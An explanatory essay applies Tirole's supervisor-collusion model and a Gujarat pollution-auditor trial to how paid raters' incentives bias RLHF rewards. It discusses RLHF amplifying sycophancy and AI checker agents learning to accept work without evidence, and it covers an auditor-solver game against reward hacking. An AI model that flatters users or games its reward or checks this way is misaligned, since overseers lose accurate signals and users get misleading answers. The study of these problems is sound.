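# How the incentives of paid raters shape what AI models are rewarded for

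## How human ratings are bought and how they train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters compare pairs of outputs and record which is better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they picked. Most of this rating is paid work. A company sets the raters' pay, decides how long a task should take and checks the results, and raters adapt to those terms as people do in any job. The question is how much those terms affect which behaviour earns the model a high reward.

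RLHF comes late in a model's training. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a paper on how widely people's preferences vary, describes the result as a document generator, which continues text but is not yet a conversational assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, usually by first fine-tuning it on example prompts with good answers and then using raters' comparisons of answers.

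### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is short and warns that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure drugs. Answer B is longer, friendlier and neatly formatted, but it wrongly says there is nothing to worry about. A rater reads both and chooses one.

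Raters comparing two answers can record how much better one is than the other. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Early RLHF work reduced the eight points to a win or loss before training, so the resulting preference label was the same whether the rater found an answer slightly better or far better. The label records only which answer the rater preferred, and both may be wrong. Comparisons work best on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, so the developer has to keep buying new ones as the model changes.

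A single label about ibuprofen teaches very little. What the developer needs is a way to score outputs that no rater has seen, and for this it fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. The link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two outputs, the chance that a rater picks A is the logistic function of the difference:

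$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the gap.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the score gap from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the gap that best matches their labels is about 1. In practice, the developer fits one reward model to many pairs at once, so the scores come to depend on features that winning outputs share, which could include accuracy, length or a friendly tone.

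In the last stage the model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write down where this process would end if it worked perfectly:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

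Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely, the score gap is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, then after training A is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as B. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on the labelled pairs to favour the outputs that raters preferred.

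### Careless labels and tilted labels

Bad labels can weaken the preference a model learns or push it towards the wrong answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges each comparison either carefully, so that the label follows the true preference, or carelessly, so that the label is random. If half the labels in the ibuprofen case are random, A's share drops from 73% to about 62%, and the fitted gap from 1 to about 0.47. The developer has wasted money and the signal is weaker, but A still comes out ahead because the random labels don't push the model towards B.

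A tilt in raters' judgement is worse. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's worked example, 20% of labels come from raters whose judgement has moved 15 percentage points in favour of some kind of output. This moves the overall preference from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12. The gap is small, but the last stage divides it by $\lambda$ and exponentiates the result. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 (a value picked for illustration), the favoured output becomes about 3.3 times as likely relative to the other. Buying more labels from the same raters does not help, because their average judgement is tilted.

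Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about raters in distress, and their paper proposes a hypothesis without measuring an effect in any real system. But their arithmetic holds whatever causes the bias in the ratings. A pay rule looks like a good candidate, since it gives everyone who works under it the same reason to bias their ratings in the same direction. Applying the arithmetic to pay is an inference and needs its own evidence.

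Some evidence from real data suggests that the choice of raters can change the verdict. In the conference paper *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters whose answers were least consistent from two existing collections of ratings. The majority view on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They explain this by saying that people often answer without a settled opinion, which has nothing to do with pay. They accept that comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad output are probably sound.

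### Human ratings in 2026

Raters are no longer the only source of reward. When a program can check the answer to a task, such as code that must pass its tests or a sum with a known result, the developer can reward the model for passing, without using raters. *RubricHub* (2026) points out that these automatic checks only work where there is a clear ground truth.

For everything else, developers use written criteria and AI-generated feedback. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for judging an output. Typically a judge, often another language model, scores the output on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. AI can also replace the human rater in comparing outputs. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model gives feedback based on a list of written principles. Developers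 can combine these methods, and people are still involved, since domain experts write some of the rubrics.

Human comparisons are still used. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning but does not specify whether people or models produced it. Neither document gives a quantity. Lambert thinks nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data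 in the latest models, and nothing in these disclosures contradicts him.

So the human share is unknown and quite possibly shrinking. If automatic checks take over the tasks with clear answers, raters will tend to be left with comparisons where it is hard to tell whether an output is good, and therefore hard to tell whether the rater judged it well.

### The terms of a rater's job

Developers commonly buy labels in bulk from an annotation vendor, a company that recruits, pays and checks the raters. Lambert describes a smallish contract of around $500,000. In his example, the two sides agree on detailed instructions, the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Each rater works for the vendor under some mix of the following terms.

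- Pay per item or per hour. Per-item pay rewards speed directly. Hourly pay does not, which gives the buyer a reason to set a pace.
- Time allotted per task. This may be a hard limit, after which the task expires, or an expected duration, after which the extra minutes are unpaid.
- Check items, also called gold or golden questions. These are tasks with a known answer, mixed into the ordinary work so that the rater cannot tell which ones count as the test.
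- Review. Another rater, or an expert, inspects or redoes a sample of the labels and may reject them.
- Agreement scores, which measure how often a rater's labels match those of other raters or reviewers.
- Loss of access. A rater with poor results gets fewer tasks or none. For someone without a fixed salary this amounts to dismissal.

According to Liu and colleagues, current quality control relies mainly on expert review, and known-answer items and agreement measures are also standard tools. Most of these terms tie pay or continued work to something the buyer can count: items, minutes, or matches with somebody else's label. Known-answer items are the exception, but they cover only comparisons whose answer somebody already knew.

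### Moral hazard, and what a third party adds

If the earlier ibuprofen question paid $1 per comparison, a conscientious rater who spent eight minutes looking up the drug interaction would earn $7.50 an hour. Another who glanced at the screen for ten seconds and picked the longer answer could in principle earn $360 an hour. These numbers are invented, but the buyer has a real problem because it can't tell from the two labels how much work went into each.

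Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to put in less effort than agreed when the other side cannot observe it. In Liu and colleagues' standard two-party model, a company (the principal) offers a contract, and an annotator (the agent) chooses a level of quality between 0 and 1 and puts in the effort it requires. They mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes of poor labels, and do not assume bad intentions. The textbook remedy is to tie pay to a signal that varies with effort.

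It is hard to tell how much effort a rater put into preference labels. Two honest raters may disagree about which output is better, so there is often no true label to check against. The quality of the finished model is a poor guide to any one rater's effort because it is known only later, is measured with a lot of noise, and reflects everyone's labels.

People who label photographs of cats face the same temptation to skimp, although a photograph usually has a true label to check against. RLHF also differs in what the labels are for. The developer wants a model with good outputs but cannot see directly which outputs are good, at least not at the scale of training, so it pays raters to examine them and report back. Those reports then determine the model's reward, and its outputs change in response.

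This has two consequences that are absent from the two-party version. First, the direction of a rater's shortcuts matters as well as their number. The ten-second rater above follows a consistent rule, "pick the longer one", rather than choosing at random. A reward model can learn that rule, and training can then act on it. Second, raters' choices can change how long later rating takes, whereas a hurried photo labeller doesn't make the next photograph easier to label. Raters save time on answers that are quick to approve, and if they approve such answers more often, training will produce more of them without anyone intending it.

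The economist Jean Tirole studied hierarchies like this, in which a principal relies on a supervisor to report on an agent. These roles correspond to the parties in RLHF as follows.

| Party | Usual role in contract papers on annotation | Role in a three-tier hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Principal | Principal |
| Rater | Agent | Supervisor |
| Model in training | Not a party | Agent |

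The middle column fits most of the research on contracts for annotation and data collection that Liu and colleagues review, as well as their own paper. By their account, Hao and Duan (2024) study annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the result towards their own interests, and the principal has to find out which annotator is most accurate. In other papers the agent collects data and is paid according to the accuracy of the model trained on it. Those papers use the model to measure the agent's work and don't examine how its outputs change with the way a company pays its raters.

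The right-hand column is an interpretation, and its weakest part is calling the model an agent, since a model has no contract or wage. The argument requires only that training makes high-scoring outputs more common, which is the purpose of the last stage of RLHF. The model doesn't have to want anything. This is enough for Tirole's analysis of a supervisor with their own interests to apply. It is less clear whether his analysis of collusion, in which the supervisor and agent make a deal at the principal's expense, also applies.

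## Tirole's model of an owner, a supervisor and a worker

The owner of a large firm cannot watch every worker, so they hire a supervisor to watch and report back. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) asked why owners so often get poor information from supervisors. He answered that supervisors and workers form coalitions, because both can gain if the report flatters the worker. His examples of three-tier chains include a manager, a foreman and a worker, and the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a student. He published the full mathematical model in 1986, in a journal article with the same main title, and later economists who study collusion inside organisations mostly start from it.

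### Four situations the owner cannot tell apart

In the 1986 model the worker produces a profit for the owner, and the profit is the sum of two things that the owner cannot see separately:

$$x = \theta + e$$

Here $x$ is profit, $\theta$ is productivity (how favourable the job's conditions happen to be) and $e$ is the worker's effort. Productivity is either low or high, and the worker finds out which before deciding how hard to work. As an invented example, suppose low productivity contributes 10 to profit and high productivity contributes 14. A profit of 16 could then mean that the worker put in 6 units of effort when productivity was low or 2 units when it was high.

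The supervisor's job is to find out whether productivity was high or low. The supervisor sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing, so there are four possible states.

| State | Productivity | What the supervisor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Proof that it is low |
| 2 | Low | Nothing |
| 3 | High | Nothing |
| 4 | High | Proof that it is high |

A supervisor can show proof to the owner, or hide it and claim to have found nothing, but cannot forge it. Economists call such proof hard information because the owner can verify it, unlike soft information, which is only the supervisor's word.

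The owner offers both contracts before anyone knows the state, and each wage can depend on the profit and on the supervisor's report. Then the worker learns the productivity, and the supervisor either finds proof or doesn't. The worker also knows what the supervisor found. The worker and the supervisor can then make a private deal. After that, the worker does the job, the supervisor reports and the owner pays.

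### Why a flat wage works, and why it stops working

If private deals are impossible, the owner can simply pay the supervisor the same wage whatever the report, so that the supervisor gains nothing by lying. A fixed wage is also the cheapest, since a supervisor who dislikes risk would want a higher average wage if their pay varied. Tirole says the hierarchy then reduces to two tiers, with the owner as well informed as if the owner had supervised the worker directly.

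The worker's pay is harder to set. In states 1 and 4 the owner has proof and can set pay and effort to match. In states 2 and 3 there is no proof, so a worker with high productivity can pretend to have low productivity, reach a profit of 16 with 2 units of effort, and collect pay meant for 6. To discourage this, the owner pays the worker extra in state 3 and asks for less effort in state 2, which makes pretending less rewarding.

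This leaves the worker better off in state 3 than in state 4. Productivity is the same in both, but the supervisor has proof of it only in state 4. In that state, the worker would give the supervisor part of the extra pay from state 3 to hide the proof. A supervisor on a flat wage has no reason to lie without a bribe, but loses nothing by accepting one.

For convenience, Tirole treats these hidden side transfers as money, but he expects most real ones to take other forms, such as favours, which could include saved effort. His evidence that the transfers distort reports is thin by modern standards. He relies on case studies such as Michel Crozier's work on a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where managers struggled to learn anything from foremen, who mostly took the employees' side.

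### The coalition constraint

To keep the supervisor honest, the owner has to make honesty worth more to the pair than hiding the proof. Write $S_i$ for the supervisor's wage in state $i$, $W_i$ for the worker's wage and $g(e_i)$ for what the effort costs the worker. The central condition is:

$$S_4 + W_4 - g(e_4) \;\geq\; S_3 + W_3 - g(e_3)$$

The left side is what the supervisor and the worker earn together if the supervisor shows the proof of high productivity, and the right side is what they earn together if the supervisor hides it. When the right side is larger, they can divide the extra so that both are better off, and the model assumes they will. Two similar conditions stop the pair from passing off state 3 as state 2 and from hiding the proof in state 1.

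A contract that meets all these conditions is collusion-proof. Tirole shows that the owner loses nothing by considering only such contracts, because the owner could write the result of any private deal into the official wages. The solution therefore involves no bribes. This makes collusion hard to detect from outside, since an organisation that pays heavily to prevent it and one that never faced it can both have no record of bribes.

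Under the best collusion-proof contract, the supervisor earns most in state 4, less in state 1 and least in states 2 and 3, where the report is empty. The supervisor's wage is now uncertain, and the cost to the owner depends on how much the supervisor dislikes that uncertainty.

A risk-neutral supervisor cares only about their average wage, so preventing collusion costs the owner nothing. In the extreme, the supervisor could pay the owner a fixed fee and keep whatever the worker produces, which would give the supervisor every reason to supervise well.

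An infinitely risk-averse supervisor cares only about the lowest wage the contract could pay. A bonus for state 4 doesn't make the job more attractive to the supervisor, so the owner cannot recover any of it by cutting the supervisor's wage elsewhere. The owner does better to give the money to the worker, who values it when signing the contract. The supervisor goes back to a flat wage, the worker earns as much in state 4 as in state 3, and the owner gains nothing from proof of high productivity.

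Neither the supervisor nor the worker wants to hide proof of low productivity, because it explains a disappointing profit and earns the worker better pay than an empty report would. The supervisor therefore reports evidence that helps the worker and suppresses evidence that hurts. In this sense the supervisor becomes, in Tirole's phrase, "an advocate for the agent". Although all the evidence the owner receives is genuine, the selection gives too favorable a picture of the worker.

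### A worked example

The teaching notes *Lecture 4. Supervision, Collusion and Delegation* contain a simpler version of the problem that needs only arithmetic. The version here uses specific numbers and adds a minimum wage for the supervisor.

- The job is worth 4 to the owner.
- It costs the worker either 0 or 1, with equal chance, and only the worker knows which.
- If the cost is 0, the supervisor finds proof of this with probability 0.6. If the cost is 1, the supervisor never finds anything.
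- The supervisor can hide proof but not forge it, and the owner can never pay the supervisor less than 0.1.
- Half of any bribe is lost on the way, for instance because the worker has to pay in awkward favours instead of cash.

Without a supervisor, the owner offers a wage of 1, which the worker always accepts, and earns 4 − 1 = 3. Offering 0 would earn the owner only 2 on average, because the worker would accept only when their cost is 0, which happens half the time.

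Suppose the owner also hires an honest supervisor at a flat wage of 0.1. The supervisor finds proof with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the owner can then offer the worker a wage of 0. Otherwise the owner offers 1. The worker's average wage falls to 0.7, so the owner earns 4 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 3.2.

Now suppose the worker can bribe the supervisor. If the supervisor has proof, hiding it raises the worker's wage from 0 to 1, so the worker will spend up to 1 on a bribe, of which the supervisor receives 0.5. A supervisor on a flat wage accepts the bribe. The owner therefore never sees any proof and pays the worker 1 every time. After also paying the supervisor 0.1, the owner is left with 2.9, which is less than the owner would earn without a supervisor.

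To keep the supervisor honest, the owner must pay at least 0.5 more for proof than for an empty report. The cheapest such contract pays 0.1 for an empty report and 0.6 for proof. The supervisor's average pay is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, and the owner earns 4 − 0.7 − 0.25 = 3.05. A supervisor who was honest without the extra pay would have added 0.2 to the owner's profit. The threat of a bribe reduces that gain by three quarters, to 0.05.

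The minimum wage affects what it costs the owner to prevent collusion. In *Lecture 4*, the supervisor earns nothing for an empty report and 0.5 for proof, which costs the owner 0.15 on average and leaves the owner with 3.15. *Lecture 4* also points out that the owner can prevent collusion for free if the supervisor can pay in advance. In this example, the supervisor would pay 0.15 at the start for the chance of the 0.5 bonus, and the owner would be back at 3.2. This is the risk-neutral result again, but it fails for anyone who can't afford a deposit, and few raters would pay to be allowed to rate.

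The supervisor is also worth less to the owner when less of a bribe is lost, that is, when the worker can more easily do something of value for the supervisor. If none of the bribe were lost, the bonus would have to be 1, and the owner would earn only 2.9 and would not hire a supervisor. The owner breaks even on hiring one when two thirds of a bribe reaches the supervisor.

### A preference label is soft information

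The contract in the example works only because the supervisor can't forge the proof. If forgery were possible, the supervisor would claim that the cost was 0 even when it was 1, and collect the 0.6. The owner would then offer a wage of 0, and the worker would refuse the job.

Tirole's working paper has an example much closer to rating. A production engineer samples the pieces a worker has made and tells the owner how many are faulty. The owner can't check the quality in time, and the engineer can fake the count. If the engineer and the worker can secretly pay each other, they choose whichever count earns them the most together and split the money. The true number of faulty pieces doesn't affect their choice, so the owner learns nothing from the reported count, however much the owner pays. Tirole concludes that the engineer is "completely useless".

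A preference label seems closer to an unverified report than to proof. When a rater records that answer A about ibuprofen is better than answer B, the developer receives only a letter and can't verify the judgement. The rater could make part of the judgement verifiable by attaching a page from a drug leaflet that describes the relevant interaction. The rater would then be like Tirole's supervisor, who can withhold evidence but not invent it. A rater has no comparable document to attach when judging that one answer has a better tone.

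Tirole's model assumes that the supervisor has a fact to report, but a rater may not have one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play, often mixed together in practice. Raters can act as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence, with judgements that help to establish what is true or right. Or they can act as an authority, with some standing of their own to decide how the model should behave. Tirole's model fits the first two roles, where a label can be wrong. If a rater is an authority on which tone people should get, the label can be careless or insincere but hardly mistaken, and the developer can only complain that the rater didn't think about it.

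### How much is left of soft reports

Tirole's conclusion about soft information proved too strong as a general claim. The main reply is *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003). In its model, the worker has a high or low cost, and the supervisor gets only a hint of which. The supervisor can misreport the hint and offer the worker a private deal.

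The supervisor's report is still useful to the owner because the supervisor doesn't know the worker's cost when offering the deal. An efficient worker can pretend to be inefficient to the supervisor, just as to the owner, so the supervisor has to leave this worker some money to get the truth. A lie that would be profitable if both sides knew everything can then cost the supervisor more than it brings in. The owner can exploit this by tying the supervisor's wage to the hint, with a reward if the supervisor hints at an efficient worker and the worker turns out to be efficient, and a fine if not.

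With a risk-neutral supervisor, this contract costs the owner nothing extra. The contract is a bet for the supervisor, so it costs the owner more as the supervisor becomes more risk-averse, and if the supervisor is infinitely risk-averse the report is worthless. The report is also worthless if the supervisor and the worker know exactly the same things, a point on which Faure-Grimaud and colleagues agree with Tirole. Oddly, the owner does best with a supervisor of middling accuracy. A supervisor who always knows the worker's cost can price a deal with the worker perfectly, so the owner in effect faces them as one party.

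None of this applies neatly to raters. The solution depends on bargaining between the supervisor and the worker, and a rater does not bargain with an AI model. It also needs something to settle the bet, which in the paper's model is the worker's cost as revealed in the contract. For a comparison of two answers, the developer would need a substitute, such as a known answer or another rater's opinion, and each has its own problems.

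Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, apply the model to a worker whose effort is hidden. The supervisor sometimes learns whether the worker tried hard, and can report anything. The owner also sees a public signal of whether the project succeeded, which is right more often than not. They find that the supervisor is useful if and only if the owner appoints them before the worker acts. A supervisor appointed early can promise the worker a fair report. If the owner rewards both for success, the supervisor wants the worker to try hard and has a reason to keep the promise. A supervisor appointed after the work is done can't influence it, and makes the most profitable report.

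Raters arrive after the model has written its answers, which puts them in the bad case. The timing is not quite the same, because raters influence the next version of the model. But an individual rater has little reason to care about that version, since the developer cannot trace its quality back to them.

### The rater's effort, which Tirole leaves out

In Tirole's model, the supervisor either finds proof or doesn't, and searching is no burden to him. Tirole says that he takes the level of supervisory effort as given, and he discusses the choice of effort only briefly, among the extensions. The main model therefore leaves out most of the problem with raters, which is how much effort they choose to put in.

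In Tirole's model without side deals, the owner can learn everything the supervisor knows by paying a flat wage. A rater on a flat wage also has no reason to lie about what they know, but has no financial reason to find out much.

Research on paying annotators concentrates on the rater's effort. It includes the work of Liu and colleagues and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which treats the annotator's level of commitment as a hidden action. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan let the rater choose whether to be truthful as well as how much effort to make, and adapt their model to pairwise comparisons. These models have only two tiers, while Tirole's has three but leaves out the supervisor's effort. A model of RLHF needs both the third tier and the rater's effort.

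Combining them gives a rough idea of what careful rating would cost. Suppose a rater's time is worth $15 an hour and checking the ibuprofen answers takes eight minutes, or $2 of the rater's time. If one check in four turns up an error that the rater can document, checking is worthwhile only if the developer pays a bonus of at least $8 per documented error. With a smaller bonus, the rater skips the check and approves whatever looks fine. The errors go unreported and the model benefits, much as the worker did in state 3. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that raters care only about money, which is untrue of many.

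### The same pattern without an agreement

An obvious objection to applying Tirole's analysis here is that an AI model can't make agreements. It can't promise a rater anything, and the rater can't threaten to report it. Collusion in Tirole's analysis depends on side deals, so without them the owner would not need to guard against it.

Selection can also produce outputs that suit the supervisor and reports that suit the agent, without any deal between them. Raters lean towards outputs that are quick to approve, and training then produces more of them.

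Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the conditions under which training amplifies a behaviour. They write about sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with what the user seems to believe, but their result on amplification holds for any feature that an output either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the share of outputs with the feature before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over outputs with the feature, $m_0$ the same average over outputs without it, and $Z$ the average over all outputs, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ the penalty for straying from the original model. Then:

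$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The feature spreads whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, whatever the reason for the higher reward. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are quick to approve, and hurried raters pick such an output over an otherwise equal one 60% of the time. The reward gap is then about 0.41. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, $m_1$ is about 7.6 times $m_0$, and the share of quick-to-approve outputs rises from 20% to about 65%, even though nobody has offered the raters anything to favour them.

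The formula also implies that training has no effect if $p$ is zero, because training can only favour outputs that the model already sometimes produces. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create one. In their computational experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They did not study pay, and the claim that a pay scheme can create such a bias still needs evidence.

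*PROVE* (2026) reports a related result for AI agents that check each other's work. An agent must accept or reject another agent's work, and is supposed to accept only with evidence. The underlying model solves 86–87% of its tasks, so an agent that accepts blindly is usually told it was right, while one that insists on evidence is told in most episodes that it was wrong. Accepting without evidence maximises the reward, and the agents drift towards it from the feedback alone. A penalty for harmful acceptances helps only if it is large enough. At a success rate of 87% the threshold is about 11 on the paper's scale, and it rises without limit as the agents get better at their tasks. The checkers are models learning within a run of episodes, so this is an analogy for human raters and not evidence about them. But the same logic seems to apply to a rater who rarely sees a bad answer and gets no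 credit for checking.

### What the analogy loses

If the pattern comes from selection, some of Tirole's conclusions no longer apply, including how to calculate the bonus that keeps the supervisor honest. In the worked example, the owner could calculate it from the most that the worker would pay, which was 1. A model pays the rater nothing, so the developer has to pay the rater more than the rater gains by approving an output, such as the value of eight minutes.

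A private deal needs trust, which takes time to build. Tirole therefore argues that long relationships help coalitions to hold, and that this is why organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Rotating raters would not help against selection, because a new rater with the same pay and time limits has the same reasons to approve the same outputs and does not need to trust the model to do so.

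The supervisor and worker in Tirole's model look for the deal that earns them the most together, whereas training selects only for reward. A feature of an answer that saves the rater ten minutes but doesn't change which answer they choose will therefore not spread for that reason. Tirole's worker can also refuse a contract, which is why the owner has to pay for the risk the worker bears. An AI model can't refuse anything in training, so half of the mathematics in Tirole's 1986 paper has no counterpart there.

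This leaves a fairly modest claim, that the terms the supervisor works under determine which evidence reaches the principal, and that the agent adapts to this. No published paper seems to apply Tirole's three-tier model directly to the people who rate outputs for RLHF, so the mapping here is a new interpretation, not an established result.

The nearest relative is probably Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They have a principal, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to inspect the answer, but the auditor is another model and earns training rewards instead of a wage. They say that training "incentivizes" a behaviour only if it makes the behaviour more likely, which avoids any claim about what a model wants. Their basic game has one equilibrium in which both sides mix their behaviour, and there the solver behaves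 well with probability

$$p_{\text{align}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}$$

where $r_{\text{catch}}$ is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, $r_{\text{audit}}$ is the cost of looking and $r_{\text{fp}}$ is the penalty for a false alarm. Every term on the right belongs to the auditor. With a reward of 1, a cost of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5, the solver behaves well 53% of the time. Doubling the reward for a catch raises this to 72%. Doubling the gap between the solver's reward for good answers and its punishment for bad ones leaves the figure where it was and halves the amount of auditing, since the auditor has less reason to look.

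This equilibrium is theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues show that play doesn't generally settle there, so they adjust the rewards continually during training. In their coding experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method cut hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. A field trial that changed how factories' pollution auditors were paid provides better evidence about people who inspect for a living.

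## A field trial that changed how pollution auditors were paid

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Until 2015, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the auditors' terms for about half of 473 factories and measured the effects on the reports and on pollution. The regulator is the principal, the auditor is the supervisor and the factory is the agent, which matches Tirole's three tiers, although the paper does not cite him.

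### Auditors who worked for the polluter

In 1995 farmers sued the state over factory waste in an irrigation canal, and the Gujarat High Court responded by ordering outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, helped fund the trial.) Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its air and wastewater, and sent the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

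The court had foreseen a conflict of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor and a low price. Most of the plants were textile plants, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. On average, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees, or $480 at the time. Duflo and colleagues infer from this gap that auditors often left some measurements out.

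To learn the true levels, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors on the old terms reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of that limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. The engineers also found 59% of plants above the limit, compared with the 7% that the auditors had reported.

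Auditors announced their visits and the engineers did not, so a plant could have run its filters properly just for the audit. That might explain some of the gap, but it hardly explains why so many of the auditors' readings landed just under the limit.

The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors reported. A wish to please the client doesn't explain this, since a very clean plant would want its auditor to report low readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors avoided the cost of measuring by writing down a figure just under the limit. The old reports therefore seem to reflect both favours to clients and attempts to save effort, in unknown proportions.

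### The new terms

The trial covered the audit years 2009 and 2010, with 233 plants on the new terms and 240 on the old ones.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, set in advance |
| Re-measurement | None that auditors expected | 20% of readings, unannounced |
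| Pay for accuracy | None | In year 2 only |

The new fee covered the average cost of a full audit plus a small margin. Engineers typically re-measured about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew this could happen, but in year 1 the researchers announced no penalty for a bad result.

In year 2 the fee depended on accuracy. For each pollutant $p$, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{engineers' reading}}{\text{standard deviation of engineers' readings}}$$

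One of the pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water. Its limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and its standard deviation was 203 at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. An auditor who reported 28 where the engineers found 191 would score (28 − 191)/203, or about −0.8.

The researchers averaged these scores across pollutants and ranked the auditors. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

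The formula keeps the sign of each error, so an overstatement for one pollutant can cancel an understatement for another. In principle, an auditor who wrote down typical pollution levels without measuring anything could score well. Duflo and colleagues do not report that anyone did this.

### More accurate reports and less pollution

Near the end of year 2, the engineers also visited a sample of plants on the old terms, so the researchers could compare reported and re-measured levels in both groups. These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, worked out from their regression estimates:

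| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old terms | 84% | 56% | 29 points |
| New terms | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors on those terms still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

Nine audit firms in year 1 and fifteen in year 2 worked under both sets of terms at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new terms. This is the trial's best evidence that the contract changed the reports, because more honest firms joining the scheme can't explain a difference within the same firm. The evidence is weaker when the same comparison uses the gap between auditors' and engineers' readings (p = 0.12).

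About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found that plants on the new terms had cut it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports a 28% fall.

This result is less certain than the one on reporting. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and the estimate falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had a record of violations. The effect is also smaller and not statistically significant among plants that submitted audits. Duflo and colleagues think this is because especially polluting plants on the old terms tended not to submit any.

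Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because an honest report that a plant was slightly over the limit rarely led to severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

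### How much of the effect comes from pay

The researchers tested all the changes together in one group because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore does not show how much random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or re-measurement contributed.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients, whatever the checks found. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason not to measure, even under random assignment.

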